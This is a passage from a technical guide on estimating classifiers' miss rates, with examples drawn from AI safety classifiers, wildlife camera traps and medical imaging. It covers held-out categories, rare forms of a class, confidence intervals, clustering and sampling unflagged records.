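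The tester has to delete all examples of the withheld category from the training data, because relabelling them as harmless would teach the classifier to ignore them. This includes examples that also have other labels. In *Aegis2.0*, annotators could give one example several harm categories, so removing only those with a particular main category would leave some related examples behind. As with held-out sites, the tester should then repeat the process for each category.

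If a guard model works from a written list of harms, the tester can remove a category from the list without retraining the model. *ProGuard* (2025) describes a test that removes half the categories at random and has the model judge whether unsafe content belongs to any that remain. Most models did poorly. The test measures whether a model can recognise that a harm is not on its list, which is a different skill from recognising that content is harmful.

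None of these tests can measure recall for harms that nobody has listed. People already understood each withheld category well enough to define it and collect examples, and there is no reason to think future harms will resemble it. The language model underneath the classifier may also have learned about copyright or fraud from its original training text, even if the developer removed every example from the safety data, but it may have no such background for a harm that appears next year.

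Ordinary tests don't count misses of unlisted harms either, because reviewers who follow a written policy label such cases as harmless. An "other harm" label helps when a reviewer notices that something is wrong. Islam and Surdeanu used data with an "others" category, on which their model's F1 was 79.8, the second lowest of 14 categories.

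## Testing on juveniles and other unusual forms of a known class

A classifier trained on thousands of images of a species may still miss many juveniles if nearly all of those images show adults. Suppose a test contains 900 adult deer, of which the classifier misses 5%, and 100 fawns, of which it misses 40%. The false-negative rate for all deer is 8.5%, so a table of recall by species would not reveal how often the classifier misses fawns.

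What counts as a miss depends on the project. If the aim is to find deer, labelling a fawn as an adult deer is harmless, but labelling it as a hare is a miss. Both are misses in a project that counts young animals.

### Why young animals are harder to recognise

Juveniles are smaller than adults and lack adult features such as antlers. Some have markings of their own, but these may not last. White-tailed deer lose their spots three to four months after birth, and people then have to judge age from body proportions. Elliott, Newbolt and colleagues (2022), in *Training and experience increase classification accuracy in white-tailed deer camera surveys*, asked 1,757 people, mostly hunters, to label camera-trap pictures of bucks, does and fawns aged six to eight months. Excluding "unknown" answers, 73.4% of the labels were correct, and the figure was 80.5% among people who had first received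 a short guide. People who mislabeled a fawn almost always called it a doe.

Elliott and colleagues knew the ages of their adult deer from ear tags but had to identify the fawns by eye, so the reference labels for juveniles may be less reliable than those for adults.

Size helps identify juveniles mainly when animals are compared within the same recording. *When One Modality Is Not Enough* (2026) describes red deer filmed from the air with colour and thermal cameras. Two flights included a juvenile, and in each it was clearly the smallest animal, with a box 0.53 times the median area in one flight and 0.60 times in the other. But the detector drew looser boxes in one of these flights, so the juvenile's box there was as large as some adult females' boxes in the other. The researchers therefore judged life stage separately for each flight.

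Chemery, Edelhoff and Bothmann (2026), in *Beyond Off-the-Shelf Models*, note that experts often decide whether a deer is a juvenile or a yearling by comparing it with other deer in the picture. Their software crops each deer and rescales the crop to 224 by 224 pixels, so the classifier receives neither the other deer nor the animal's original size in the picture.

### Few tests report recall by age

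Direct measurements of recall by age are scarce, partly because few datasets record age. *What Does Animal Re-Identification Learn?* (2026) reports a shortage of datasets that have sex or age labels and enough individual animals. *Improving Wildlife Management with AI* (Mustafić, Dachs and colleagues, 2024) describes 68,000 Austrian images with age recorded where possible, but reports results only by species. One of its example pictures shows two fawns barely visible in a meadow.

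Young animals are not always harder to detect. *AI-Driven Real-Time Monitoring of Ground-Nesting Birds* (2024) describes a model that detected curlews at 11 nesting sites in Wales, with a recall of 90.6% for adults and 92.4% for chicks. But the model had a separate class for chicks, and every class had roughly 1,100 or more training images. A model trained mostly on adults, with a single label for all curlews, might miss many more chicks.

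Plants also have juvenile forms. *WeedNet* (2025) tested a weed classifier on pictures quite unlike its training data. The classifier correctly identified 34.1% of plants at an early growth stage, 54.1% at a middle stage and 50.0% at a late stage. Fine-tuning, or further training, raised these figures to 88.8%, 94.3% and 85.0%, so young plants no longer had the lowest accuracy. Some of the improvement probably came from adapting to the new type of picture rather than from learning what young plants look like.

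### What a confidence filter removes

The German red deer study provides some indirect evidence on recall by age. Chemery and colleagues used 3,392 camera-trap images from a Bavarian forest, with each deer's age labelled by biologists. By default, their software discards boxes with a MegaDetector confidence below 0.96, because these may be empty or show only a small part of an animal. The table gives the number of boxes before and after this step.

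| Age | All boxes | Confidence of 0.96 or higher | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 2,946 | 573 | 19% |
| Yearling | 420 | 92 | 22% |
| Juvenile | 517 | 59 | 11% |

The filter removed 89% of the juveniles and 81% of the adults, which lowered the number of juveniles per 100 adults from about 18 to 10. Chemery and colleagues nevertheless describe the mix of ages before and after filtering as approximately the same. Wildlife managers use ratios like this to judge how well a herd is reproducing. The difference in removal rates would be very unlikely to arise by chance if every box were independent, but boxes showing the same animal are not independent.

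MegaDetector's score measures confidence that a box contains an animal, whatever its age. Juveniles may score lower because they are smaller or more often hidden by vegetation. The table leaves out animals that the detector missed completely or that were too small to trigger the camera.

### An age classifier that may always answer "adult"

Chemery and colleagues trained an age classifier on the boxes that passed the filter. Over 24 runs, it had an average accuracy of 90.68%, a precision of 82.22% and an F1 of 86.24%. The precision and F1 figures are averages over the age classes, weighted by the number of animals in each.

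The three figures are almost exactly what a model would get by answering "adult" every time. Suppose a share p of the test animals are adults. The model is right about all of them and wrong about the rest, so its accuracy is p. Its precision for adults is also p, and its recall for adults is 1. Chemery and colleagues score a class as zero if the model never predicts it, so only adults contribute to the weighted averages:

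weighted precision = p × p = p²

weighted F1 = p × 2p ÷ (1 + p) = 2p² ÷ (1 + p)

If p, the share of adults, is 90.68%, the weighted precision is 82.23% and the weighted F1 is 86.25%, each 0.01 percentage points above the published figure. Rounding can explain this difference. The study reports 2,070 predictions across the runs, and if 1,877 of them were for adults, the formulas give 90.68%, 82.22% and 86.24%, which match the published figures.

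This is an inference from published averages, not a finding of the study. A confusion matrix, which counts the predictions for each true class, would confirm or refute it, but the paper does not include one. Other patterns of error could produce similar averages, though a match this close would be a remarkable coincidence. The sex classifier does not fit this pattern. At its accuracy of 92.53%, a model that always gave the same answer would have a weighted precision of 85.6%, but the published precision is 92.79%.

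The 2,070 predictions also exclude 1,530 that a second filter removed because the age classifier's confidence was below 0.75. Before this filter, about 78% of the animals were adults. If the inference is right, the filter kept about 67% of the adults but only 24% of the young animals, so the classifier would have been less confident about young animals. It would still have labelled every young animal that passed the filter "adult".

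Chemery and colleagues consider the accuracy high enough for tasks such as monitoring population growth and setting hunting quotas. A classifier that labels every deer "adult" would have zero recall for juveniles and so be useless for counting them.

Averages can make it hard to spot a model that always gives the same answer. In *Assessing Suicide Risk in Arabic Crisis Helpline Calls*, Ma, El Hachem and colleagues (2026) trained models to identify high-risk callers to a Lebanese helpline. One model predicted "no" for every call and was still 70% accurate, because 70% of the calls were not high-risk. On a separate task, other models predicted "yes" every time. Both kinds of model had a macro F1 between about 33 and 41, so only recall distinguished them.

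### Hidden stratification in medical imaging

Medical researchers have studied the same problem in X-rays. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) uses the term "hidden stratification" for unrecognised groups of cases within a class that can affect a model's performance.

The main example is pneumothorax, or collapsed lung. A model trained on a large public collection of chest X-rays had an AUC of 0.87 for this condition. A radiologist who reviewed its errors noticed that many of the missed patients had no chest drain, the tube used to treat the condition. The AUC was 0.94 for patients with a drain and 0.77 for those without one. About 80% of the positive cases had a drain, so the overall figure mostly reflected performance on patients already being treated. The model was worse at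 finding untreated patients, who were in more danger.

The group with low recall can also be too small to lower the average much. A model for hip fractures found 98.1% of 643 fractures but only 90.0% of the 38 that the radiologist described as subtle. It therefore missed subtle fractures about five times as often as fractures overall.

### Early, partial and indirect forms of harm

Some harms also take forms that lack the usual signs. A grooming conversation may begin with friendly questions, and a person planning an attack may ask for one step of a procedure at a time. A would-be fraudster may not know the technical terms that experts use in test prompts. Judging a message on its own can also remove context that would help identify the harm, much as cropping a photo can remove the adults beside a fawn.

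*BingoGuard* (2025) reports recall by severity on a test set of 988 language model responses. For privacy violations, level 1 is general discussion, level 2 is general instruction, level 3 is detailed instruction and level 4 is instruction that someone could act on directly. The table gives the share of responses at each level that seven models flagged as harmful.

| Model | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 |
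|---|---|---|---|---|
| LlamaGuard2-8B | 8.5% | 39.7% | 73.4% | 65.6% |
| LlamaGuard3-8B | 10.2% | 46.4% | 77.3% | 75.3% |
| WildGuard-7B | 6.5% | 50.0% | 86.0% | 83.4% |
| MD-Judge-7B | 17.2% | 62.3% | 90.3% | 90.4% |
| GPT-4o | 21.1% | 68.5% | 93.4% | 93.3% |
| ShieldGemma-7B | 14.7% | 69.9% | 93.6% | 94.3% |
| BingoGuard-8B | 19.3% | 75.2% | 95.2% | 96.7% |

The low figures at level 1 partly reflect policy. BingoGuard's developers left level 1 out of the training data for harmful responses because including it hurt results on other tests, possibly because other policies treat such responses as safe. The results at level 2 are better evidence of a weakness, since even the best model missed a quarter of those responses.

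Recall can fall as severity rises. WildGuard and the two LlamaGuard models caught fewer responses at level 4 than at level 3. In the helpline study, all five language models that processed the Arabic transcripts had lower recall for callers who described a method, intent or plan than for those with less specific suicidal thoughts. With English translations, this was true of three out of five. But the test contained only 18 high-risk calls, so each call changed recall by more than five percentage points.

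Wording, as well as severity, can affect how often a classifier misses a harm. Song, Escobar-Viera and colleagues (2025), in *Two-Stage Voting for Robust and Efficient Suicide Risk Detection on Social Media*, tested models on suicidal posts from Reddit, most of them explicit, and on 1,605 posts that expressed suicidal thoughts indirectly, for example through metaphor. The false-negative rate of a fine-tuned BERT, a small language model, rose from 3.3% on the Reddit posts to 11.5% on the indirect ones. For GPT-5 with a prompt asking for balanced professional judgement, it rose from 15.2% to 48.3%. GPT-4o-mini with a similar prompt did slightly better on the indirect posts. A language model wrote all the indirect posts, so some of these differences may be due to the change of source rather than the indirect wording.

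A different prompt told GPT-5 to look for subtle signs and lean towards "suicidal", and it then missed only 1% of the indirect posts. But its F1 and recall on the Reddit posts with this prompt imply a precision of only about 55%, in a dataset where half the posts were suicidal. So a test of indirect forms also needs harmless cases that resemble them, such as jokes about exams or sad song lyrics.

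Partial information is another unusual form. *ReasoningShield* (2025) defines a "potentially harmful" category for information that could help with misuse but is not specific, complete, severe or actionable enough to count as "harmful". Its model had an F1 of 82.4% on this category and 91.9% on the "harmful" one, though F1 does not show how much of the difference came from misses. *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) also describes a middle tier, "controversial", which operators can choose whether to enforce. Testers should state whether they count a "controversial" label as an alarm, because that choice can change recall for borderline forms.

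There is less evidence for early stages. *Revisiting Early Detection of Sexual Predators via Turn-level Optimization* (2025) reports that most research on grooming detects it only after the conversation is complete. A tester can cut each conversation at several points, for example after 10, 25 and 50 messages, and measure recall at each. Reviewers should label the shortened versions too, because the first ten messages may contain no evidence of harm.

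### Running a test by form

The tester should begin by asking domain experts to list the forms each harm can take. For fraud, an investigator might list first contact with a victim, a request for one missing document, and a plan written in slang. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues call this approach schema completion and warn that it can't reveal forms the experts leave out, so they also recommend reviewing errors for patterns, which is how the radiologist noticed the chest drains.

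A computer can help by grouping cases that have similar internal features in the model and comparing error rates between groups. In the pneumothorax data, 17% of cases in the high-error group had drains, compared with 84% in the low-error group. The same method failed to separate the known subgroups in a collection of bone and joint X-rays. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) suggests that such methods can fail because training encourages models to ignore variation irrelevant to the diagnosis, so their internal features may not separate the cases they get wrong.

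The tester then sets a minimum number of positives for each form before seeing any results, and collects more for any form that falls short. The tester should also check whether a form comes mostly from one source. In a polar bear dataset described in *What Does Animal Re-Identification Learn?*, two zoos had only females, so a model could use the enclosure to guess a bear's sex. The researchers therefore also held out whole zoos. Partial requests that all come from one contractor could give a safety classifier a similar shortcut.

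The tester can also withhold one known form of a harm from training, just as they can withhold a whole category. For example, a team could train a classifier on requests for complete malware and test it on requests for single components. If a second classifier, also trained on single-component requests, misses just as many of them, the form is hard to recognise even with training examples.

The tester should count the positives of each form before and after every filter. Suppose a test has 500 complete harmful requests and 500 partial ones. A fast first-stage classifier passes 480 of the complete requests and 350 of the partial ones to a second classifier, which catches 90% of the complete requests it receives and 80% of the partial ones. The whole system catches 432 complete requests (86%) and 280 partial ones (56%). A tester who measured only the second classifier would find recalls of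 90% and 80% and miss most of the difference between the forms.

Filters used to build the test set need the same check. Ma and colleagues included only calls lasting five to ten minutes, so their results do not cover longer ones. The *ReasoningShield* test set leaves out examples on which no two of the three reviewers agreed, and reviewers probably disagree most about borderline forms.

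## How many positive cases the test needs

Splitting a test by site, language, harm category and form leaves fewer positives in each part, so the tester has to work out how many each part needs. Adding harmless records doesn't make the false-negative rate more precise, because that rate is the share of positives the classifier misses. In the million-record example, the classifier missed 10 of 100 positives. A test with the same 100 positives and only 10,000 harmless records would measure the rate just as precisely.

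### When the classifier misses nothing

A classifier that catches every positive in a test may still miss some in use. If its true false-negative rate is p and its misses are independent, the chance that it catches all n positives is (1 − p)ⁿ. With a 5% rate and 20 positives, this chance is 36%, so a perfect score is weak evidence that the rate is below 5%.

To claim with 95% confidence that the rate is below p, the tester needs enough positives that a classifier with a rate of p would catch them all at most 5% of the time:

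(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n = ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − p)

The table gives the number of positives needed, rounded up. The last two columns extend the calculation to tests with one or two misses.

| Claim, with 95% confidence | No misses | One miss | Two misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| False-negative rate below 5% | 59 | 93 | 124 |
| Below 1% | 299 | 473 | 628 |
| Below 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,742 | 6,294 |

A shortcut called the rule of three gives nearly the same answers. Since ln(0.05) is almost −3 and ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small, n is about 3 ÷ p. Conversely, after n positives without a miss, the upper bound on the false-negative rate is about 3 ÷ n, or about 3% for 100 positives.

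*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies the same arithmetic to tests that use prompts designed to draw harmful outputs from a model. The eight public test sets in the study have between 250 and 2,100 prompts each. If a model's true rate of harmful outputs is 0.1%, a set of 520 prompts has a 59% chance of producing none. Even the largest set has fewer than the 2,995 prompts needed to rule out that rate.

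A good classifier can fail a test that allows no misses. With a true miss rate of 0.5%, it has only a 22% chance of catching all 299 positives. Using 628 positives and allowing two misses raises its chance of passing to 39%. The tester has to choose the number of positives in advance, because adding more after each failure until the classifier passes raises the chance of a false claim above 5%.

### When the classifier misses a few

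Suppose a classifier misses 2 of 100 positives. The exact (Clopper-Pearson) 95% interval for its miss rate runs from 0.24% to 7.04%. If the true rate were 0.24%, two or more misses would happen only 2.5% of the time, and if it were 7.04%, two or fewer would happen only 2.5% of the time. The true rate could therefore be more than three times the measured 2%.

Many reports use a simpler formula based on the normal distribution:

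rate ± 1.96 × √(rate × (1 − rate) ÷ n)

For 2 misses in 100, the formula gives an interval of −0.7% to 4.7%, which includes impossible negative rates and excludes plausible rates above 4.7%. With no misses, the interval has zero width. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated tests with 3 to 100 questions. Even at 100 questions, the formula's 95% intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time, averaged over all levels of accuracy. The formula works worst when accuracy is near 0% or 100%, and developers want their safety classifiers to be near 100%.

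Bowyer and colleagues prefer a Bayesian interval or the Wilson interval (a different approximation), because exact intervals are usually wider than necessary. But the Wilson interval's upper limit can be too low when there are no misses. With the one-sided version, 52 positives without a miss would be enough to claim a miss rate below 5%, although a classifier with a miss rate of exactly 5% has a 6.9% chance of catching all 52. An exact interval is safer for claiming that misses are rare.

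### Finding positives by random sampling

If one record in 10,000 is harmful, a tester has to sample about 3 million records at random to find 299 positives. The number found varies by chance, so the tester would need about 3.3 million records to be 95% sure of finding at least 299. At one minute per record, reviewing 3 million would take about 50,000 hours, or almost 28 years of full-time work. Showing that the miss rate is below 0.1% would take ten times as many records. Reviewing only the records the classifier flagged wouldn't help, because the misses are all among the others, but there are faster ways to search those.

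Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) faced this problem in *Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability*, when they tried to build a classifier that almost never failed to block machine-written story continuations in which a character was injured. They paid people to find injuries that the classifier missed, then trained new versions on these examples.

The test set contained 100,033 story excerpts with continuations. Two people labelled each one, and a third settled disagreements. Of the continuations, 2,447 (2.4%) contained an injury. The original classifier missed two of these, and the three later versions missed three, two and two. The exact interval for the miss rate is 0.01% to 0.30% with two misses and 0.03% to 0.36% with three, so the test could not show whether the extra training had helped. Even a version with no misses would have had an upper bound of 0.12%.

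These low rates also depended on very cautious thresholds that made the classifiers block about a quarter of harmless continuations. Injuries were fairly common in the stories, but at a prevalence of 1 in 10,000, the same number of excerpts would have contained about ten positives.

Ziegler and colleagues called random sampling "very expensive" for such reliable classifiers. They also measured how long people took to find a miss when they were trying to. With a tool that suggested wording changes, the average was 13 minutes for the original classifier and 26 minutes for the final one. Search time showed a difference that random sampling had not, but it doesn't measure how often the classifier would miss injuries in ordinary use.

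Running two classifiers on the same positives makes a comparison more precise, and *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends analysing the results in pairs. Only the positives that one classifier catches and the other misses help show which classifier misses fewer. Suppose a new classifier catches ten positives that the old one missed, and misses two that the old one caught. If the two were equally good, a split at least this uneven would happen only 3.9% of the time. Ziegler and colleagues had at most five such cases for any pair of classifiers, which is too few to show a difference.

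### How many positives published tests contain

A false-negative rate of 17.1%, like the one for GPT-6 Astra on biology requests, could come from 6 misses in 35 positives or 60 in 350. The exact confidence interval would be about 7% to 34% in the first case and 13% to 22% in the second. The number of positives is as important as the percentage, but developers often leave it out. In nine safety disclosures from AI developers, Kaur found only one harm rate reported with exact counts of both failures and trials.

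Readers can sometimes work out the number of positive cases from other reported figures. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) describes a classifier that Anthropic built with the US National Nuclear Security Administration to detect conversations about developing nuclear weapons. Anthropic reported that the classifier caught 94.8% of the harmful test prompts, raised no false alarms and labelled 96.2% of all prompts correctly. According to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*, the test used more than 300 synthetic prompts.

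Since there were no false alarms, every error was a miss. Misses were 3.8% of all prompts and 5.2% of the harmful ones, so about 73% of the prompts (3.8 ÷ 5.2) were harmful. A test with 316 prompts, including 231 harmful ones of which 12 were missed, would match all the published figures. The exact interval for the false-negative rate would then be about 3% to 9%.

The test would also have had only 85 harmless prompts, so the false-positive rate could be as high as 3.5%. At that rate, a million ordinary records would produce about 35,000 false alarms. The prompt counts are inferred from rounded percentages, but any test of about this size would leave similar uncertainty. Anthropic called the testing preliminary.

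### Positives that come in clusters

The calculations so far assume independent positives. But if a branch blocks one camera's view, the classifier may miss most of the animals there, so 100 images from that camera are much less informative than 100 images from 100 cameras.

Statisticians measure this similarity by the intraclass correlation, ρ. It is 0 if results from the same site are no more alike than results from different sites, and 1 if the classifier always catches either all or none of the positives at a site. With m positives from each site, the design effect is the factor by which clustering increases the variance of the estimate:

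design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

The effective sample size is the number of positives divided by the design effect. It is roughly the number of independent positives that would be equally informative. For 1,000 positive images from 10 sites with ρ = 0.3, the design effect is 1 + 99 × 0.3 = 30.7, so the images are about as informative as 33 independent positives. The table compares other ways to collect images with the same ρ.

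| Sites | Positives per site | Total positives | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 33 |
| 10 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 33 |
| 50 | 20 | 1,000 | 149 |
| 100 | 10 | 1,000 | 270 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

Collecting ten times as many images from the same ten sites adds almost no information. The effective sample size can't exceed the number of sites divided by ρ, the within-site correlation, so adding sites usually helps more than collecting more positives per site.

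Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured the effect on tests of AI models. One test used school mathematics problems made by filling templates with different names and numbers. When Qiu drew 100 problems from 100 templates, the standard deviation of a model's score across draws was 2.7 percentage points. With ten problems from each of ten templates, it was 9.2 points. Confidence intervals calculated without accounting for the templates were about equally wide in both cases, but they contained the true score in 99% of draws with 100 templates and only 51% with ten.

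In that test ρ was about 0.74. The median ρ across AI systems was only 0.034 for programming tasks taken from 12 software projects. Neither test measured a safety classifier's misses, and the two values differ so much that a safety team has to estimate ρ from its own data.

One way to allow for clustering is to calculate a clustered standard error, as Miller recommends:

clustered SE = √(SE² + (1 ÷ n²) × sum of (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄))

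Here SE is the ordinary standard error, s is 1 for a miss and 0 for a catch, s̄ is the average of s, and the sum covers every ordered pair of different positives i and j from the same site. If positives from the same site tend to be missed together, the sum is above zero and the clustered standard error is larger than the ordinary one. Miller found that it was three times as large on a reading test with several questions about each passage.

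This correction is unreliable when there are few clusters. Qiu tried a related method that estimates uncertainty by repeatedly resampling whole clusters. Its 95% intervals contained the true score 85% of the time with ten templates, 53% with two software projects and never with one project. The method failed with one project because a single project gives no information about how projects differ. Qiu recommends estimating ρ from earlier results or from a pilot test with at least 15 sources.

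The tester also has to decide what counts as a cluster. In the Ontario study, the 104 missed images came from 23 events, so the miss rate was much less certain than if each image had come from a separate event. For safety classifiers, a cluster might be a user, a customer or a family of copied prompts. Kaur points out that a hundred attacks by one expert count as one trial if the expert adapts each to the result of the last.

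Counting units that are too small can make an error-free result look stronger than it is. *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026) reports a test with no false detections in 20 components, which gives an upper bound of 13.9% on the false detection rate. Counting each component separately under different operating conditions gives 54 units and lowers the bound to 5.4%. The paper bases its safety claim on the 20 components and treats the finer count as descriptive.

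### Average recall and recall at the next site

A company with many customers may want to know the classifier's average recall across all of them, but a new customer needs to know the recall on their own traffic, which is much harder to predict.

Fomin's six collections of malicious prompts show how different the answers can be. The false-negative rates ranged from 1.1% to 57.2%, with an average of 27% and a standard deviation of 21 percentage points. Treating all 23,120 prompts as independent would give a margin of error of only 0.6 points for the pooled rate. With the six collections as the units, the formulas are:

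average over collections: 27 ± 2.57 × 21 ÷ √6

next collection: 27 ± 2.57 × 21 × √(1 + 1/6)

The factor 2.57 comes from the t-distribution and accounts for having only six collections. The interval is about 5% to 49% for the average and zero to about 85% for the next collection, so these results are almost no help in predicting the next collection's rate. The calculation is rough, because rates can't fall below zero and the collections were not a random sample. Adding more prompts from the same six collections would barely narrow either interval.

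A beta-binomial model suits false-negative rates better. It gives each site its own rate, drawn from a beta distribution, which always lies between 0 and 1:

rate at a site ~ Beta(dθ, d(1 − θ))

misses at the site ~ Binomial(positives at the site, rate at the site)

The average miss rate is θ, and d controls how similar the sites are, with ρ = 1 ÷ (d + 1). If θ is 10% and d is 10, half the sites have a miss rate below 7.4%, but one in twenty has a rate above 28%. Even if the tester knows the average exactly, a new customer's miss rate could therefore be almost three times as high.

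In simulations by Bowyer and colleagues, only a Bayesian version of this model gave reliable intervals for the average at every sample size they tried. But they generated the data from the same model, which gave it an advantage.

A random-effects model does a similar job on the scale of log odds:

log odds of a miss at a site = μ + u

Here μ is the value for a typical site and u is the site's deviation from it, drawn from a normal distribution. The tester can add terms for language or input length. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) recommends models of this family for AI tests. NIST's summary of that work, *New Report*, distinguishes accuracy on a fixed set of questions from accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. Predicting the value for one new site adds uncertainty, because that site may be far from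 average.

No model can precisely estimate the spread between sites from only a few of them. If ten sites have a standard deviation of 10 points, the true standard deviation could plausibly be anywhere from 7 to 18 points. If all sites are drawn at random from the same population, the next one also has a 1 in 11 chance of being worse than all ten. The zero-miss formula applies to sites too. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than 5% of sites exceed some maximum miss rate, the tester needs 59 randomly chosen sites that all stay below it, with enough positives at each site to confirm that it does.

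Clustering also makes a test with no misses weaker evidence. Suppose the average false-negative rate is 1%, d is 10, and the test has 30 positives from each of ten sites. If the 300 positives were independent, the chance of no misses would be 4.9%. Under the beta-binomial model it is about 24%, and the tester would need 21 such sites, or 630 positives, to bring it below 5%. Putting the effective sample size of 82 into the zero-miss formula would give 44%, which is too pessimistic here. Kaur advises against combining effective sample sizes with exact intervals because the design effect describes variance, while an exact interval needs a whole number of independent trials.

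### Many slices at once

As with small groups in a held-out site test, the worst result among many slices usually exaggerates how bad the worst slice is. Even with 50 positives in each slice, if 20 slices all have a true false-negative rate of 10%, there is a 70% chance that at least one will have a measured rate of 18% or more. To find out whether such a slice is really bad, the tester should collect new positives for it and calculate its rate from those alone. Including the original positives would bias the rate upward, because the slice was singled out for its high rate on them.

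Good luck causes the opposite error. If all 20 slices have a true miss rate of 5% and the tester runs 59 positives on each, there is a 63% chance that at least one slice will have no misses and wrongly pass as better than 5%. A simple remedy is to divide the 5% risk of a false claim by the number of slices. At a risk of 0.25% per slice, each slice needs 117 positives without a miss instead of 59, for a total of 2,340.

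When a team can't collect that many, it can use partial pooling, which moves each slice's measured rate towards the average. The fewer positives a slice has, the further its rate moves:

pooled rate = (d × average rate + misses) ÷ (d + positives)

The average has the same weight as d extra positives. *Fast Bayesian Methods for Uncertainty Quantification in Sparse AI Evaluation* (2026) uses this formula with d fixed at 2 to predict an AI system's success rate from a few results. A beta-binomial model can instead estimate d from the differences between slices. The invented examples below use an average of 10% and d = 10.

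| Misses / positives | Measured rate | Pooled rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 / 10 | 0% | 5% |
| 3 / 10 | 30% | 20% |
| 30 / 100 | 30% | 28% |
| 3 / 5 | 60% | 27% |

If the slices are similar, the pooled rates will be closer to the true rates on average, and the worst slice will look less extreme. But pooling can hide a slice where the classifier does fail. Suppose the last row is a language the classifier handles badly, with a true false-negative rate of 60%. The pooled rate is 27%, and its 95% interval of 8% to 51% excludes the true rate. The exact interval from the five positives alone, 15% to 95%, is clearly too wide to be reassuring.

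The tester should therefore report the raw counts beside the pooled rates, and pool slices only when there is reason to think they are alike. The tester should not use results from languages the classifier was trained on to estimate the miss rate for a language missing from the training data.

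## Finding the cases the classifier missed

A tester can count a classifier's misses only if someone finds them, but reviewers of live traffic usually open only the records it flagged. Suppose the classifier flags 1,000 records and reviewers confirm that 600 are harmful. Its precision is 60%, but its recall could be almost anything, because nobody knows how many of the unflagged records are harmful. Statisticians call the resulting error verification bias. The term comes from medicine, where doctors often give the definitive test only to patients whose first test was positive, and so rarely learn which patients with a negative result were sick.

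The bias is easier to overlook when a few misses come to light. If users report 30 harms that the classifier missed, the classifier has caught 600 of the 630 known harms, or 95%. That is its recall only if users reported every miss. Facebook (2021) published a similar figure for hate speech. Of the hate speech it removed, its systems had found over 97% before anyone reported it, up from 23.6% when it began publishing the figure. Facebook warned that this rate does not show what its systems miss. The calculation leaves out any hate speech that neither the systems nor users found.

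To measure recall, reviewers have to check some of the records the classifier didn't flag. The best source of these records is a pilot in which the classifier scores real traffic without acting on it. Once a classifier blocks requests, the traffic changes, because a blocked user may rephrase the request or give up, and a banned user sends nothing more. For the most dangerous harms, a company can't switch off its existing safeguards for a test. It can still run a new classifier silently behind the old one, but the result covers only harms that the old one missed.

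### Sampling below the threshold

Misses are usually more common just below the threshold than among the lowest scores, so it makes sense to divide the records into score bands and review a larger share of the higher bands. In this invented pilot, the classifier scores 1,000,000 records, and reviewers check every alarm and a random sample from each lower band.

| Score band | Records | Reviewed | Positives found | Estimated positives |
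|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above the threshold | 1,000 | 1,000 | 600 | 600 |
| Just below it | 9,000 | 900 | 27 | 270 |
| Low | 990,000 | 3,000 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 4,900 | 627 | 870 |

The last column scales up what the reviewers found:

estimated positives in a band = positives found × (records in the band ÷ records reviewed)

Reviewers opened one in ten records in the middle band, so each positive they found there counts as ten. This is a Horvitz–Thompson estimator, which weights each reviewed record by one divided by its chance of review. The estimated recall is 600 ÷ 870, or 69%.

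Score bands let reviewers find many more missed cases in the same amount of time. If they had opened 3,900 records at random from the 999,000 without an alarm, they would have found only about one of the 270 positives in the middle band, instead of 27.

Most of the uncertainty in recall comes from the low band, where a sample of 3,000 records contained no positives. By the rule of three, the rate there could be as high as 0.1%, or about 990 positives among 990,000 records. That would bring the total to 1,860 positives and recall down to 32%. The middle band adds much less uncertainty. Its 95% interval runs from about 180 to 390 positives, which on its own would put recall between 61% and 77%.

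Each low-score record in the sample represents 330 others, so a single positive among them would have lowered the estimated recall from 69% to 50%. A harmless record wrongly marked as harmful would lower the estimate just as much, so several people should check every apparent positive among the low-score records. Reviewing 30,000 low-score records without finding a positive would raise the lower figure for recall from 32% to about 62%, but would take 500 hours at one minute per record.

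*Counting the Uncounted* (2026) uses score bands to check a model that identifies pregnancies documented in police reports of road crashes. Reviewers checked a large share of the reports with a model probability between 0.30 and 0.95, but only 25 of those below 0.30. They found one pregnancy that the model had missed, which counts as 4.9 after weighting. It was not among the 25 reports below 0.30. The published weights imply that each of those 25 represents about 59 reports, so a miss there would have counted about twelve times as much. Finding no misses in 25 reports is also consistent with up to 11% of that band being missed pregnancies.

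### Giving each record its own chance of review

Importance sampling replaces the bands with a separate chance of review for every record, usually based on its score. If the reviewers make n draws, and each draw picks record i with probability qᵢ, the estimate is

estimated misses = (1 ÷ n) × sum of (zᵢ ÷ qᵢ)

Here zᵢ is 1 if the reviewed record is a miss and 0 if it isn't, and the sum covers the n draws. A record with a high q is drawn more often but counts for less each time. These effects cancel out, so on average each draw gives the true number of misses. This holds for any probabilities, as long as every record that could be a miss has some chance of review.

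A poor choice of review chances can still make the estimate very unstable. Suppose reviewers make 4,000 draws from 999,000 records. If every record has the same chance of review, each miss they find counts as about 250. A miss with 20 times the average chance counts as about 12, but one with a twentieth of the average chance counts as about 5,000. Finding one of these low-chance misses would outweigh everything else in the sample, and finding none would leave the estimate too low.

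Perez, Maji and Sheldon (2023), in *DISCount*, used importance sampling to count roosting birds on weather radar and damaged buildings in satellite images. Their detectors were too inaccurate to use alone, with errors of 149% for the birds and 136% for the buildings. Instead, the researchers used the detector's counts to decide which days or image tiles people should check, and then corrected the detector's total:

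estimated total = detector's total × average of (true count ÷ detector's count)

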